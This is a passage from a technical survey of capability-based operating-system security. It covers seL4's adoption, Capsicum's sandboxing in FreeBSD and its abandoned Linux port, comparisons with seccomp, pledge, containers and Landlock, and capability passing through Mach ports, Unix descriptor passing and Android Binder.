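The engineering company ABB is at an earlier stage. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a talk by ABB's Philipp Scholl on evaluating seL4 for protection and control equipment in energy and transport. ABB wanted to run safety-critical functions and ordinary services on the same hardware, and to update the services without recertifying everything. Its existing software goes back decades and comes from several teams and operating systems. The talk describes a trial and covers its results, limitations and unsolved problems.

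### The shortage of expertise

Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and admits that it is hard to use. Most successful deployments came from close collaboration with its creators or from companies that hired several graduates of their university, UNSW Sydney. So a lack of software has held back seL4 despite its proofs, as it held back Hydra and EROS.

Heiser's group is trying to fill the gap with LionsOS, a set of small components for embedded systems, the computers built into machines and appliances. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Developers can also run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines, though these run more slowly. The designer of a LionsOS product decides in advance which components may communicate, and the tools set up the capabilities. NIO's POSIX services likewise let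 programmers write much of their code in a familiar way. Both systems make seL4 easier to adopt by hiding capabilities from application programmers.

### L4 kernels in phone chips

seL4 belongs to a family of microkernels that began with L4 in the 1990s. Other members reached far more devices, notably through Qualcomm, which built L4 kernels into the modem chips of mobile phones in the 2000s. The early L4 kernels, such as the one that Shapiro's team compared with EROS, addressed messages to thread numbers and were not capability systems.

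Some later L4 kernels adopted capabilities, including OKL4, a commercial descendant, and Fiasco, now called the L4Re microkernel. A total for all phones with an L4 kernel would therefore mix capability systems with others. It would be good evidence that small kernels are practical in mass-produced devices, but it would provide little evidence about capabilities. Heiser names L4Re as the only commercial embedded operating system, apart from those based on seL4, that does not rely on ACLs, but he leaves out Google's Fuchsia.

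### QNX and what buyers pay for

BlackBerry's QNX is also a microkernel system for cars and other equipment, but it has neither seL4's capability model nor a comparable proof. Heiser points out that QNX has had critical vulnerabilities and, because it uses ACLs, is open to confused deputy attacks. Car makers have still used it in more than 275 million cars, according to an abstract by Nils Brand of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference.

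Their choice shows that they do not object to microkernels. QNX offers them a POSIX interface, drivers, technical support and safety-certified versions, which probably matter more to most buyers than how the kernel represents authority. NIO had to write its own POSIX services for seL4, and in 2024 it still listed safety certification of its core services as future work. QNX is also decades older, so its lead partly reflects an early start. The comparison cannot show how many buyers would choose seL4 if it came with the same software and support at the same price.

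Regulation may give buyers a new reason to pay for proofs. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products, and companies can meet them by following official standards. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the Foundation, proposed three additions to the draft standard for operating systems, covering formal proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted all three, although the standard was not yet final when Andronick described the additions for the 2026 conference. seL4 would benefit because it is verified, but a verified kernel that used ACLs could qualify too.

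## Porting experiments: Capsicum in FreeBSD and Linux

Capsicum adds capabilities to Unix, so programmers can convert existing programs one at a time while the rest run as before. Capsicum programs use FreeBSD's existing file system and networking, whereas NIO had to write its own for seL4. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google presented the design in 2010. Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD's standard kernel since version 10.0, according to the University of Cambridge's *Capsicum for FreeBSD*. Google also adapted it for Linux, but the main Linux kernel never included it.

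### Capability mode step by step

An ordinary Unix file descriptor is close to a capability, but it permits too much. A program that has opened a file only for reading can usually still change the file's access permissions by calling `fchmod()` on the descriptor. Capsicum therefore gives each descriptor a set of rights, with separate rights for reading, writing, changing permissions and so on. The original design, described in *Capsicum* by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, had about 60 rights. A program can remove rights from a descriptor but never add any, and it can pass the weakened descriptor to another program.

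Limiting a descriptor achieves little if the program can simply open the file again by name. Capability mode closes that route:

1. The program starts with its user's ambient authority and opens the files, directories, devices and network connections it will need.
2. It calls `cap_rights_limit()` on each descriptor to remove the rights it will not use.
3. It calls `cap_enter()`, and the kernel marks the process as being in capability mode. The process cannot remove the mark, and every process it starts inherits it.
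4. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that depend on a global namespace, meaning a set of names that all programs share, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. A call to `open()` returns an error, whatever the user's permissions.

A process in capability mode can still obtain new descriptors, either by receiving them from another process or by using `openat()` to open a file below a directory for which it already has a descriptor. With a descriptor for `/lib`, for example, it can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. The 2010 version rejected every path containing `..`, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise have escaped by rearranging the directories during a lookup.

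Many of the kernel's shared names are less obvious than file paths. Programs read and change system settings through the `sysctl` call, which can also reveal the machine's network connections. About 60 of more than 15,000 settings are available in capability mode, according to FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page.

### Converting tcpdump

The program tcpdump captures network traffic and prints it as text. It parses packets that anyone may have sent, and its parsing code has a history of vulnerabilities. It suits Capsicum well because it opens the capture device at the start and then repeats a single loop. Watson and colleagues added two lines just before the loop that call `cap_enter()` and report any error.

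They then listed the file descriptors that tcpdump still held and found that it could read from the user's terminal, so an attacker who took over tcpdump could have recorded keystrokes. A few more lines of code limited tcpdump to writing to the terminal. The whole conversion took about ten lines.

Capability mode also broke tcpdump's translation of numeric network addresses into names. The standard library reads the necessary configuration file only when a program first looks up a name, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode and could not open the file. Watson and colleagues solved this by switching to a library that sends its queries to a separate program on the same machine. Software often postpones work such as reading this file in order to start faster, so a programmer cannot find every resource a program needs by reading its opening lines.

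### Casper, the helper service

FreeBSD's general solution is Casper, which performs tasks that programs in capability mode cannot perform themselves. Its first services looked up network names, user accounts and groups, read system settings, and supplied random numbers. Before Casper, FreeBSD's tcpdump could enter capability mode only if the user had turned off name lookups. With Casper, it can print names while in capability mode.

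*Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* (Freeland, 2025) explains how a program uses Casper's networking service. Before calling `cap_enter()`, the program opens a general channel to Casper, requests the networking service, and closes the general channel so that it cannot request other services. Later it calls `cap_getaddrinfo()` instead of `getaddrinfo()`. This sends the name to a Casper process outside the sandbox, which looks it up and returns the result. A service can also return a descriptor, such as a connected network socket.

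An attacker who controls the confined program can also send requests to Casper. Unless the programmer sets limits, the networking service will look up any name and connect to any address. Freeland's example limits it to looking up one website on one port, which is attenuation applied to a service. Casper makes conversion easier, but the protection depends on the programmer setting these limits as carefully as the rights on descriptors.

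### The experiments of 2010

Watson and colleagues converted four programs.

| Program | Purpose | Lines added or changed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Displays network traffic | About 10 | Not measurable |
| dhclient | Obtains a network address | 2 | Not measurable |
| gzip | Compresses files | 409 | 2.37 ms per run |
| Chromium | Web browser | About 100 | Not reported |

Capsicum needed only small changes to dhclient and Chromium because developers had already divided both programs into processes with different privileges. Capsicum strengthened the existing boundaries between those processes. After the two-line change to dhclient, its confined process could still write arbitrary log messages and alter its database of network addresses. Later FreeBSD versions removed some of these powers. For example, the process can now overwrite the address file but not read it.

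gzip had no such division. Watson and colleagues split it into a main process, which opens the files, and a confined process, which receives one descriptor for input and one for output and does the compression. Most of the 409 lines, which made gzip's source code 16% longer, pass requests between the two. At first the new version was faster than the old one. The team had forgotten to send the user's chosen compression level to the confined process, so it was using the wrong algorithm. The compiler could not catch this mistake, since both processes had a correctly defined variable for the level.

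The 2.37 milliseconds was the time needed to start the second process, and it did not depend on the file's size. For files of about 512 kilobytes, the two versions were within 5% of each other. A user who compressed thousands of tiny files one by one would notice the difference, though giving them all to a single gzip command would spread the delay across them. The capability checks added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on a descriptor, which was 10% of the quickest operation tested and 4% of a 10,000-byte read.

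These timings counter the old complaint about speed for ordinary Unix programs, although they come from Capsicum's designers and one 2010 computer. The gzip conversion is better evidence of how much programming effort least privilege requires. Watson and colleagues called programmability the largest problem, because splitting a program creates several processes that exchange messages, which are harder to write and debug.

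### Six sandboxes for Chromium

Chromium displays each web page in a separate process, called a renderer. Its developers had used a different sandbox on each operating system, and Watson and colleagues compared five of these with their own Capsicum sandbox.

| System and method | Lines of code | Main weakness they identified |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, ACLs | 22,350 | Did not cover network connections or some USB sticks |
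| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | Left the network open and needed a helper with root privilege |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Granted broad rights through a policy kept apart from the code |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Put all renderers in one shared domain with broad rights |
| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 | Allowed renderers to read any file |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Had no separate policy for tools to analyze |

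seccomp, which restricts the system calls a program may make, then allowed only reading, writing and exiting. Chromium needed thousands of lines to forward everything else to a trusted part of the same process.

The line counts make Capsicum look simpler than it was. The FreeBSD version could use Chromium's existing code for passing files and messages to confined renderers, and it borrowed the Mac version's code for shared memory. A team that started with an undivided browser would have needed far more than 100 lines under any of the six methods. The weaknesses are better evidence because they follow from what each mechanism can control, although nobody attacked the six versions under equal conditions. For example, the Windows sandbox depended on ACLs, so it could not protect anything that had no ACL.

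### Programs that know nothing of Capsicum

Most Unix programs fail if they start in capability mode. Many fail before their own code runs, because the kernel cannot follow the path in the program file to the run-time linker, which finds and loads shared libraries. Even if the linker ran, it could not open the libraries. Other programs fail when they call functions such as `open()` and `stat()` with ordinary paths. CloudABI, a later programming interface based on Capsicum, left out the calls that depend on global names, but programmers still had to adapt their code to it.

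Anderson, Godfrey and Watson (2017), in *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum*, tried to confine programs without changing them. Their experimental tool, capsh, prepares everything from outside:

1. It opens the program, the run-time linker and the directories that contain shared libraries.
2. It opens the directories the program will be allowed to use and records which path each descriptor stands for.
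3. It enters capability mode and starts the linker directly, passing it the program as a descriptor instead of a path.
4. The linker loads a library called libpreopen, which replaces the standard `open()`. When the program asks for a file, libpreopen looks for an already open directory that contains it and calls `openat()` on that directory.

Anderson and colleagues ran unmodified programs this way, but only simple ones whose needs capsh could list in advance. The method also doesn't specify who decides what a program may use. They suggested treating a file name in the user's command as permission to open that file. That would work for `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, but a browser or an email program chooses most of its files and connections while it runs.

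Other work has made it easier to convert programs deliberately. *Security Sandboxing Using ktrace* (Freeland, 2023) describes an extension to FreeBSD's tracing tool that logs what capability mode would block while the program still runs normally. The programmer gets a list of things to fix, but it covers only the code that ran during the trace.

### Use in FreeBSD today

The University of Cambridge's project page lists 13 programs in FreeBSD's base system that use Capsicum. They include tcpdump, dhclient and several storage services, but not gzip. The remote login program OpenSSH also uses it on FreeBSD, to confine the process that checks passwords and keys.

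Capsicum is rare outside the FreeBSD base system. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the C and C++ source code of 30,763 FreeBSD packages in 2023 and found Capsicum calls in 43, or 0.14%. Only 34 packages called `cap_enter()`, without which a program keeps its ambient authority. After a fresh installation of FreeBSD, 3 of the 47 running processes used Capsicum.

 

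The large browsers are the most important gap. On Mozilla's bug tracker, val's request to confine Firefox, *Implement sandboxing on FreeBSD with Capsicum*, is still open at the lowest priority, with an unfinished patch. Alhindi and Hallett's count nevertheless seems to include Firefox packages, so a Capsicum call in the source code does not prove that a program runs confined. In January 2023, a contributor proposed "rudimentary" Capsicum support for Chromium's renderers in FreeBSD's *www/chromium*, so the 100-line conversion of 2010 had evidently not become a lasting part of the FreeBSD version.

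Small programs can also be awkward to port. gmid, a server for the web-like Gemini protocol, needed only 28 lines for Capsicum, but its developer first had to split it in two. gmid starts other programs on request, and these would have inherited capability mode and might have failed.

### The Linux port

Meredydd Luff wrote the first Linux version of Capsicum in 2012 while an intern at Google. David Drysdale, a Google engineer, built on it, and Laurie announced the new code in October 2013 in *capsicum-linux codebase* (Laurie, 2013). Drysdale asked the kernel's developers for comments on 30 June 2014 in *Adding FreeBSD's Capsicum security framework (part 1)* (Drysdale, 2014). His patches changed 118 files, largely because he had to specify the required rights in about 100 places where the kernel looks up a descriptor.

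Corbet (2014), in *Capsicum for Linux*, predicted that kernel developers would be hard to persuade, since many saw little value in new security systems and seccomp could by then run small filter programs that might, in theory, impose the same restrictions. Paolo Bonzini, who worked on the virtual machine software QEMU, liked the idea of rights on descriptors but feared that the number of rights would keep growing. He suggested attaching a filter program to each descriptor instead. Drysdale answered that FreeBSD had added only five rights between versions 9 and 10, and that filters would not have access to everything they needed to check. Some system calls keep their instructions in the program's memory, where a filter cannot distinguish a read from a write.

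Eric Biederman (2014) objected to the whole design in *Adding FreeBSD's Capsicum security framework*. Biederman argued that Unix descriptors had been capabilities for over 20 years, so Linux needed only a way to lock the restrictions it already kept for each open file. Drysdale replied that those restrictions were too coarse, since they did not stop `fchmod()`. They also belonged to the open file, which several descriptors can share, so a program could not keep write access while giving another program a read-only descriptor for the same open file. This reply is convincing, because attenuation means passing on fewer rights than one keeps.

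Biederman also complained that Capsicum had no revocation. Drysdale pointed to the usual workaround, which is to revoke access through an intermediary. Linux Journal's *diff -u* recounts that Ben Laurie, one of Capsicum's designers, had explained in 2011 that built-in revocation would require the kernel to track which capabilities came from which. Drysdale did not think the 2011 discussion had reached a firm conclusion. seL4 keeps such records, so built-in revocation is feasible, though it adds overhead.

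Biederman's other comparison with seL4 is harder to dismiss. seL4 offers programs far fewer system calls, and he argued that a kernel layer people rely on needs a proof or at least a very close audit. Drysdale answered that Capsicum aimed for some of seL4's benefits without a massive migration. That is a fair defence, but the compromise leaves a large, unproved kernel in the trusted computing base. *Security audit of the Capsicum and bhyve subsystems* (2024), by the security firm Synacktiv for the FreeBSD Foundation, later examined the FreeBSD kernel code that a confined program can reach and FreeBSD's virtual machine software. The Foundation announced that the audit found 27 problems, 7 of which attackers could not exploit. The total covers both subsystems, so it is not a count of escapes from Capsicum.

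Google archived the Linux port on 31 October 2022. Maste (2026) notes in *capsicum-test* that FreeBSD is now the only user of the test suite Google wrote for the port. In 2017, a commenter on *The inherent fragility of seccomp()* (2017) called merging the code more a political problem than a technical one. But merging it would also have placed a technical burden on kernel developers, who would have had to maintain rights checks throughout the kernel for programs that mostly did not yet use them.

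### What Linux adopted

Linux adopted some similar standalone features. Drysdale had offered a separate option that confines `openat()` to a directory. Sarai later proposed a version with origins in Drysdale's patch and Capsicum, and Linux 5.6 included it in a new system call, `openat2()`. According to Sarai's *openat2* (2020), the container software LXC was still the call's only user in October 2020.

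Linux also gained `execveat()`, which runs a program from a descriptor and which Drysdale had needed for the port. It later added process descriptors, called pidfds, which, like Capsicum's, let one process refer to another by a descriptor instead of a number from a shared list.

None of these features removes ambient authority. `openat2()` protects a well-behaved program, such as one that unpacks archives, from a file name designed to lead it outside the intended directory. But an attacker who takes over the program can call the ordinary `open()` instead, which capability mode would have blocked.

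## Adoption compared: why seccomp, pledge and containers spread further

Seccomp, pledge and containers have spread further than Capsicum, and Landlock, a newer Linux feature, is gaining users. Each removes part of a program's ambient authority, whereas Capsicum's capability mode removes nearly all of it. *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* suggests a standard for judging such tools. If a malicious document takes over a word processor, the program may be able to corrupt its own output files, but it should not be able to search the user's home directory for private keys.

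### What each tool takes away

Seccomp restricts which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a program can make. Linux has had it since 2005, and most programs that use it now install a filter, a short piece of code that the kernel runs at every call. The filter examines the call's number and raw arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or kills the process. When a call takes a file path, the argument is only a pointer to the path's text. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, filters may not follow pointers, which prevents a program from changing the text between the check and its use. Seccomp can therefore stop a word processor from opening any more files, but it cannot let the word processor open a document while blocking access to a file of keys.

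OpenBSD's pledge takes away classes of operation. A program that calls `pledge("stdio rpath", NULL)` promises to do only basic input and output and to read files, and the kernel kills it if it tries anything else. The `stdio` promise alone covers 69 system calls. A companion call, unveil, restricts which paths a program can access. After a program unveils one directory for reading, files elsewhere appear not to exist. Beck explains in *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* that the project needed both because a pledged Chrome "could still go after my ssh keys".

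A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a shared set of names, such as process numbers or mounted file systems. Rutgers University's *Application Sandboxing* describes how containers combine namespaces with control groups, which limit memory and processor time, and with Linux's division of root privileges into separate units. Most container engines add a default seccomp filter. A word processor in a container without the user's home directory could not read the keys stored in that directory. Salaün (2024) points out in *Landlock* that namespaces were designed to change what processes see, not to enforce access rules, and that letting ordinary users create them has repeatedly caused security problems.

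Landlock, which Salaün wrote, limits access to files and the network. Any process can use it without administrator rights:

1. The process creates a set of rules and lists the kinds of access to deny by default, such as writing files or making TCP connections.
2. It adds exceptions, for example reading anything below `/usr` or connecting to port 53.
3. It applies the rules to itself. From then on, it and its children can add restrictions but never remove any.

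The table compares these tools with capability mode. The line counts come from Alhindi and Hallett and are for gmid, the small server that also runs on FreeBSD.

| Tool | Who must act | Code changes | Unmodified programs | What stays within reach | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Developer, or whoever launches the program | 549 lines | Run if the launcher installs a suitable filter | Whatever the allowed calls can reach | New calls, processors and library versions can break filters |
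| pledge and unveil | Developer | 96 lines | Run unrestricted | Whatever the promises and visible paths cover | OpenBSD must keep its kernel and standard library in step |
| Containers | Packager or administrator | None | Run | Everything in the container, and the shared kernel | Engines must update default filters for new calls |
| Landlock | Developer, or user with a launcher | Three system calls and the rules | Run under a launcher | Files already open, and access the kernel version cannot restrict | Programs must check which version the kernel supports |
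| Capability mode | Developer | 28 lines | Mostly fail | Resources behind the program's descriptors | Kernel developers must decide which new calls and settings to permit |

Capsicum needed the fewest lines, so the amount of code cannot explain its small following. In *Comparing sandboxing techniques*, Polo (2021), the developer of gmid, describes splitting the server in two, which both seccomp and Capsicum required. Programs that a pledged process starts do not inherit its promises, so Polo could confine both halves on OpenBSD. But an attacker who takes over a pledged program with permission to start others may be able to start one without restrictions.

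The need for upkeep is most visible in Landlock, whose interface has reached version 12. In the kernel documentation, *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) tells developers to detect the version and drop whatever the running kernel does not support. The same program is therefore less confined on an older system. Before version 8, for example, the rules covered only the thread that applied them and its children, not the process's other threads.

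### Where the tools are in use

Alhindi and Hallett's 2023 count of packages, and of processes running after a fresh installation, covered three other systems besides FreeBSD.

| System | Tool | Packages that call it | Confined processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | seccomp | 406 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | seccomp | 396 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | pledge, unveil | 114 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
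| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 43 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

Few developers choose any of these tools themselves. Even Debian's share is inflated, because 97 of its 406 packages are versions of Firefox, most of which differ only in language. Seccomp spread through a few very popular programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Android and the Linux service manager systemd, and through container engines. When Landlock added three system calls to Linux, the engines' default filters blocked them, and Landlock's developers had to ask each engine's maintainers to allow them.

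The OpenBSD project itself did most of the work of adding pledge to programs. Belopuhov (2016) reported in *OpenBSD project status update* that version 5.9, the first release with pledge, used it in 453 of 707 base-system programs but in only 14 outside packages. Almost all the base programs use it today. Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) followed 19 releases in *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* and found that adoption grew steadily. They conclude that adopting such tools is not necessarily as troublesome as the literature suggests. That holds for programs whose maintainers also control the operating system, but the 1.48% adoption rate among outside packages is a better guide for other programs.

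Most major Linux distributions enable Landlock by default. In 2023 Alhindi and Hallett found no package that used Landlock to confine itself. Landlock's *Integrations* now lists more than 50 projects, among them the Ladybird browser, Arch Linux's package manager and several sandboxes for AI agents. The list also includes programming libraries and six proposals that the projects had not yet accepted, including those for systemd and the container runtime runc. Because the Landlock project has not audited the code, the list is better evidence of interest in Landlock than of actual protection.

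XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool and library, had supported Landlock for only a short time when an attacker disabled the sandbox in 2024 while inserting a backdoor. The attacker had spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust. Salaün takes this as a clear sign that Landlock disturbs attackers. It also shows a weakness of any sandbox written into a program's own source code, because whoever controls the code can switch the sandbox off, whereas the attacker could not have reached a container's filter.

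### Seven developers, seven filters

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked seven developers with seccomp experience to confine a 115-line program that checked whether a port on a remote server was open, logged the result and renamed the log when it grew too large. The developers had an hour and could use any documentation.

The developers produced seven different filters, six of which worked. Those six allowed between 9 and 27 system calls and added between 19 and 298 lines. Two developers, one of whom had ChatGPT write the filter, allowed every call they saw in a trace of the running program. This allowed 15 calls the program did not need, including one that starts other programs. The trace also missed a call the program needed, because the log had not grown large enough to be renamed. Two filters blocked the call the program uses to exit after an error. Only one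 developer restricted the arguments of any call.

Published software checks arguments more often. Alhindi and Hallett's earlier study found that about 80% of the Debian and Fedora packages with seccomp do so. But developers also take shortcuts. Three packages share copied filter code, and the wallpaper program xwallpaper uses seccomp to reproduce pledge's `stdio` promise, call by call. By contrast, the network tool arping has a strict seccomp filter that allows nine calls, some only with particular arguments, while its OpenBSD version unveils the entire file system.

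Simpler tools do not prevent this kind of looseness. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Pledge*, a review that praises pledge overall, says the sandboxes for Firefox and the network monitor Suricata allow nearly everything. In 2019 it also found more than two dozen pledge calls in OpenBSD's own source code that allowed both network access and writing or creating files, without an unveil call on the same line. Adoption figures therefore overstate how closely these programs follow least privilege.

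The trial also helps explain Capsicum's difficulties. The test program could have opened its log before entering the main loop, which would have allowed a stricter filter. Capability mode practically requires such rearrangement, but none of the six developers with a working filter attempted it. One said, "I don't want to modify my entire program". When Alhindi and Hallett asked for an ideal design, many participants described something like a container around the dangerous code. Seven people are too few to represent developers in general, and the time limit discouraged large changes, but the participants already knew and used sandboxing.

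### Testing the explanations

Developers could add these tools to one program at a time, which was probably necessary for wide adoption. A post on flak, an OpenBSD developer's blog, argues that adding pledge to everything, even trivial programs, proved the concept, because after a hundred conversions the next hundred looked manageable. Hydra and EROS did not allow gradual adoption. Capsicum does, so gradual adoption cannot explain why pledge spread further than Capsicum.

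Adoption also depends on who converts the programs, but pledge and Capsicum differ more in what each conversion requires. FreeBSD's developers maintain their own base system, just as OpenBSD's do, and could have converted hundreds of programs. In Capsicum's capability mode, tcpdump's name lookups failed because the library opened a configuration file too late. Under pledge, a program adds the `dns` promise, and the kernel lets it read that file at any time. OpenBSD's developers can build such exceptions into the kernel because they know where the system keeps its files. File locations vary between Linux systems, so Linux's developers can't rely on fixed locations in the same way.

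The exceptions have also caused security problems. OpenBSD 7.9, released in 2026, added a special call that lets the standard library open a few system files regardless of the program's promises. Alfredo Ortega then showed that an attacker with root privilege could place links in the time zone directory and use the call to read other files.

Firefox allows a fairly direct comparison. Mozilla's version has supported pledge since 2018 and unveil since 2019, while the request for Capsicum support is still open. OpenBSD and FreeBSD are both minor platforms for a browser, so the number of users is unlikely to explain the difference. But part of pledge's advantage came from promises loose enough to leave Firefox's design mostly unchanged.

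Backing from large companies is a weaker explanation. Two of Capsicum's four original authors worked at Google, which also paid for the failed Linux port, while pledge came from a volunteer project. Landlock's developers do work for large companies. Salaün was at Microsoft in 2024 and at Cloudflare by October 2026, according to the programme entry for *Update on Landlock* (Salaün and Noack, 2026). Even so, Landlock took five years and 34 versions to enter Linux. Companies probably mattered more as users, because Chrome and Android brought seccomp to people who had never heard of it.

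Packaging is the best explanation for the spread of containers. A container holds a program together with the libraries it needs, so the program runs the same way on different machines, which is useful even to people with no interest in security. Containers come with a default seccomp filter, so packaging also accounts for much of seccomp's reach. It does not explain the spread of pledge, which does nothing for packaging.

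The remaining explanation, that capability systems required new software, is too strong for Capsicum, since tcpdump needed only about ten lines of changes. Salaün more accurately says that Capsicum often requires bigger changes to an application's design, and sometimes helper services such as Casper. The evidence from gmid, Firefox and the seven developers supports this, because people accepted extra code, even hundreds of lines, more readily than a new structure.

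### Calls and the objects behind them

Capability advocates reply that the popular tools are easier because they check less. A filter checks the call but not the object it affects. In the 2025 trial, all six working filters allowed the calls for opening and writing files, because the program kept a log, and five of them didn't limit which files. Under those five, an attacker who took over the program could have written to any file its user was allowed to change, including the list of keys accepted for logging in to the user's account. With capability mode and a descriptor for the log's directory, the attacker could have reached only files in that directory.

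Watson and colleagues give the less obvious case of `fexecve()`, which starts a program from a file descriptor. Its arguments contain no path, but the kernel still opens the run-time linker by its path. A filter that examined the arguments would not detect this. Capsicum blocks the access whichever call caused it, because its check is inside the kernel function that resolves all paths.

Linux developers have largely accepted this argument. The kernel's documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes seccomp as a tool for sandbox developers. Salaün began Landlock in 2016 as an extension of seccomp, then abandoned that approach because the system call layer was the wrong place to check file access. Landlock now attaches its rules to files and directories.

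Landlock behaves like a capability system in one respect. If a confined process opens a file without the right to truncate it, the descriptor keeps that limit even when the process passes it to an unconfined one. But when a process opens a file through a directory descriptor, Landlock applies the process's rules, not any rights attached to the descriptor, so a confused deputy remains possible. A rule that let Tymshare's compiler write in its own directory would also have let a user name the billing file. A narrower rule would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have named the statistics file.

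Even if the advocates' argument is right, seccomp is still useful because it also protects the kernel. When a filter blocks a system call, attackers can no longer probe the kernel code behind it for flaws, and Salaün describes this as seccomp's original purpose. Limiting rights on files reduces that exposure much less, and Landlock, pledge and containers all depend on a large kernel, as Capsicum does.

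## Use at scale: Mach ports, descriptor passing and Android Binder

Phones and personal computers constantly pass capabilities between programs, on a scale that none of the research systems approached. Apple (2026) reported in January more than 2.5 billion active devices, and Google's *The Android Show* (2025) reported more than 3 billion active Android devices. Apple's systems use Mach ports and Android uses Binder. Both also pass Unix file descriptors between programs, as Linux desktops do. Few application programmers handle these references directly, and both companies have added checks on the identity of the program using a reference.

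### A port right in a Mach message

Mach is a microkernel from Carnegie Mellon University that Apple built into XNU, the kernel of macOS and iOS. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) explains that XNU combines Mach with the FreeBSD kernel and works mostly as a single monolithic kernel. Apple joined the parts because a direct call is much faster than a message, according to its *Mach Overview*. Mach's capabilities therefore control how programs communicate with one another and with the kernel, but they do not isolate the kernel's parts from one another.

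A port is a queue of messages that the kernel keeps. A program can use a port only through a port right, which Apple describes as a capability. There are three kinds:

- A receive right lets its holder take messages from the port. Each port has exactly one.
- A send right lets its holder put messages into the port. Many programs can hold send rights to the same port.
- A send-once right allows a single message. Programs use it mainly for replies, as KeyKOS used resume keys.

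A program refers to its rights by number, and each program has its own table of numbers. Suppose a photo editor wants a helper program to use a colour-conversion service. Following the rules in the manual page Apple's *mach_msg*, the transfer works like this:

1. The editor has a send right to the service under the number 0x1203. It also has a send right to the helper's port.
2. It writes a message to the helper that contains 0x1203 and an instruction to copy the send right. It adds an instruction to make a send-once right from a reply port whose receive right it holds.
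3. The kernel checks that 0x1203 is a send right in the editor's table. While the message waits in the queue, the kernel keeps a reference to the port itself, because the number would mean nothing in the helper's table.
4. When the helper receives the message, the kernel enters the right in the helper's table under an unused number, such as 0x907, and puts that number in the message. If the helper already had a send right to this port, the kernel would reuse the existing number.
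5. The helper sends its requests to the service through 0x907 and reports back to the editor with the send-once right.

The editor could have moved its send right instead of copying it. A receive right can only be moved, and the recipient takes over the service. Clients are unaffected because their send rights still work and their messages wait in the queue during the move. If the holder destroys the receive right, the port disappears and every send right to it becomes useless. This revokes every client's access at once, so a service that may need to cut off one client has to give each client its own port.

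To offer weaker access, a service creates a second port that accepts fewer requests, because a send right has no list of permitted operations that a program could shorten. Mach does this for many of its own objects, which have a control port for changing the object and a name port for harmless queries.

Application programmers seldom see Mach ports. According to a library description on Rust Digger, a catalogue of Rust software, Apple built XPC, its most widespread system for communication between programs, and I/O Kit, its interface to device drivers, on Mach ports. A programmer who uses XPC asks for a service by name and calls its functions.

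### An open file sent over a local socket

*Mach ports*, part of the documentation for Darling, a project for running macOS software on Linux, compares a port right to a file descriptor for one end of a pipe. But a pipe carries only bytes, so Unix programs pass descriptors over a local socket, a two-way channel between programs on the same machine. Chromium's main process uses one to send open files to renderers whose sandbox stops them from opening files themselves.

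Wayland, the display system on many Linux desktops, uses descriptor passing to put windows on the screen:

1. A program asks the kernel for a block of memory that behaves like a file and receives, for example, descriptor 7. It draws the contents of its window there.
2. It calls `sendmsg()` on its socket to the display server and lists descriptor 7 in a special part of the message.
3. The kernel looks up 7 in the program's table and attaches a reference to the open file.
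4. When the display server calls `recvmsg()`, the kernel puts the reference in the first free place in the server's table, perhaps 23. The server can now read the picture directly from the shared memory.

Other programs can't read this picture, because they have no descriptor for the memory. Under X11, the older display system, all programs share the same window numbers, and a program can normally use one to read another program's window.

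Descriptor passing works well for transferring authority, but it gives the sender little control over how much authority the receiver gets or how long the receiver keeps it. Without Capsicum, a sender that wants to keep write access and pass on only read access has to open the file a second time. The sender also cannot take the descriptor back, and the receiver's copy still works after the sender closes its own. If a program shares a block of memory with a display server and shrinks the block while the server is reading it, the server may crash, so Linux lets the program seal the block against shrinking before sending it.

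### An object reference in Android's Binder

Android apps run in separate processes and use Binder to call objects in other processes. A driver in the Linux kernel keeps a table of object references for each process, which the process refers to by handles. The media controls in Android's notification area show how a reference passes from one process to another. The handle numbers in this example are invented.

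1. A music app asks the system server, the process that runs most Android services, to create a media session. The system server creates a controller object and puts a pointer to it in the reply.
2. The Binder driver records the object and enters a reference to it in the app's table. It replaces the pointer in the reply with handle 14.
3. The app attaches handle 14 to a notification and sends the notification to the system server. The object belongs to the system server, so the driver turns 14 back into the original pointer.
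4. The system server forwards the notification to the process that draws the controls. The driver adds a reference to that process's table and supplies handle 52. When the user taps "pause", the process calls the controller through 52.

Android treats a media session's controller as a capability. An app needs special permission to list every media session on the phone, but it can control a session without that permission if the session's owner has given it the reference. The app's programmer sees only a "session token" and a few functions that accept it. Binder messages can also carry file descriptors, so an app can receive an open file from a service even if it lacks permission to open that file by name.

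### Name services and identity checks

In a strict capability system, whoever starts a program chooses its first references. Android instead gives nearly every process handle 0, which leads to a service manager that looks up other services by name. Apple's equivalent is the bootstrap server. HackTricks, a wiki on security testing, points out that any program can get a send right to this server, and that the server cannot verify a program's claim to a service name. A malicious program might therefore pose as the authorization service and approve every request. Apple guards against this by keeping the names of system services in protected configuration files. Android and Apple's systems also restrict which services some programs may look up.

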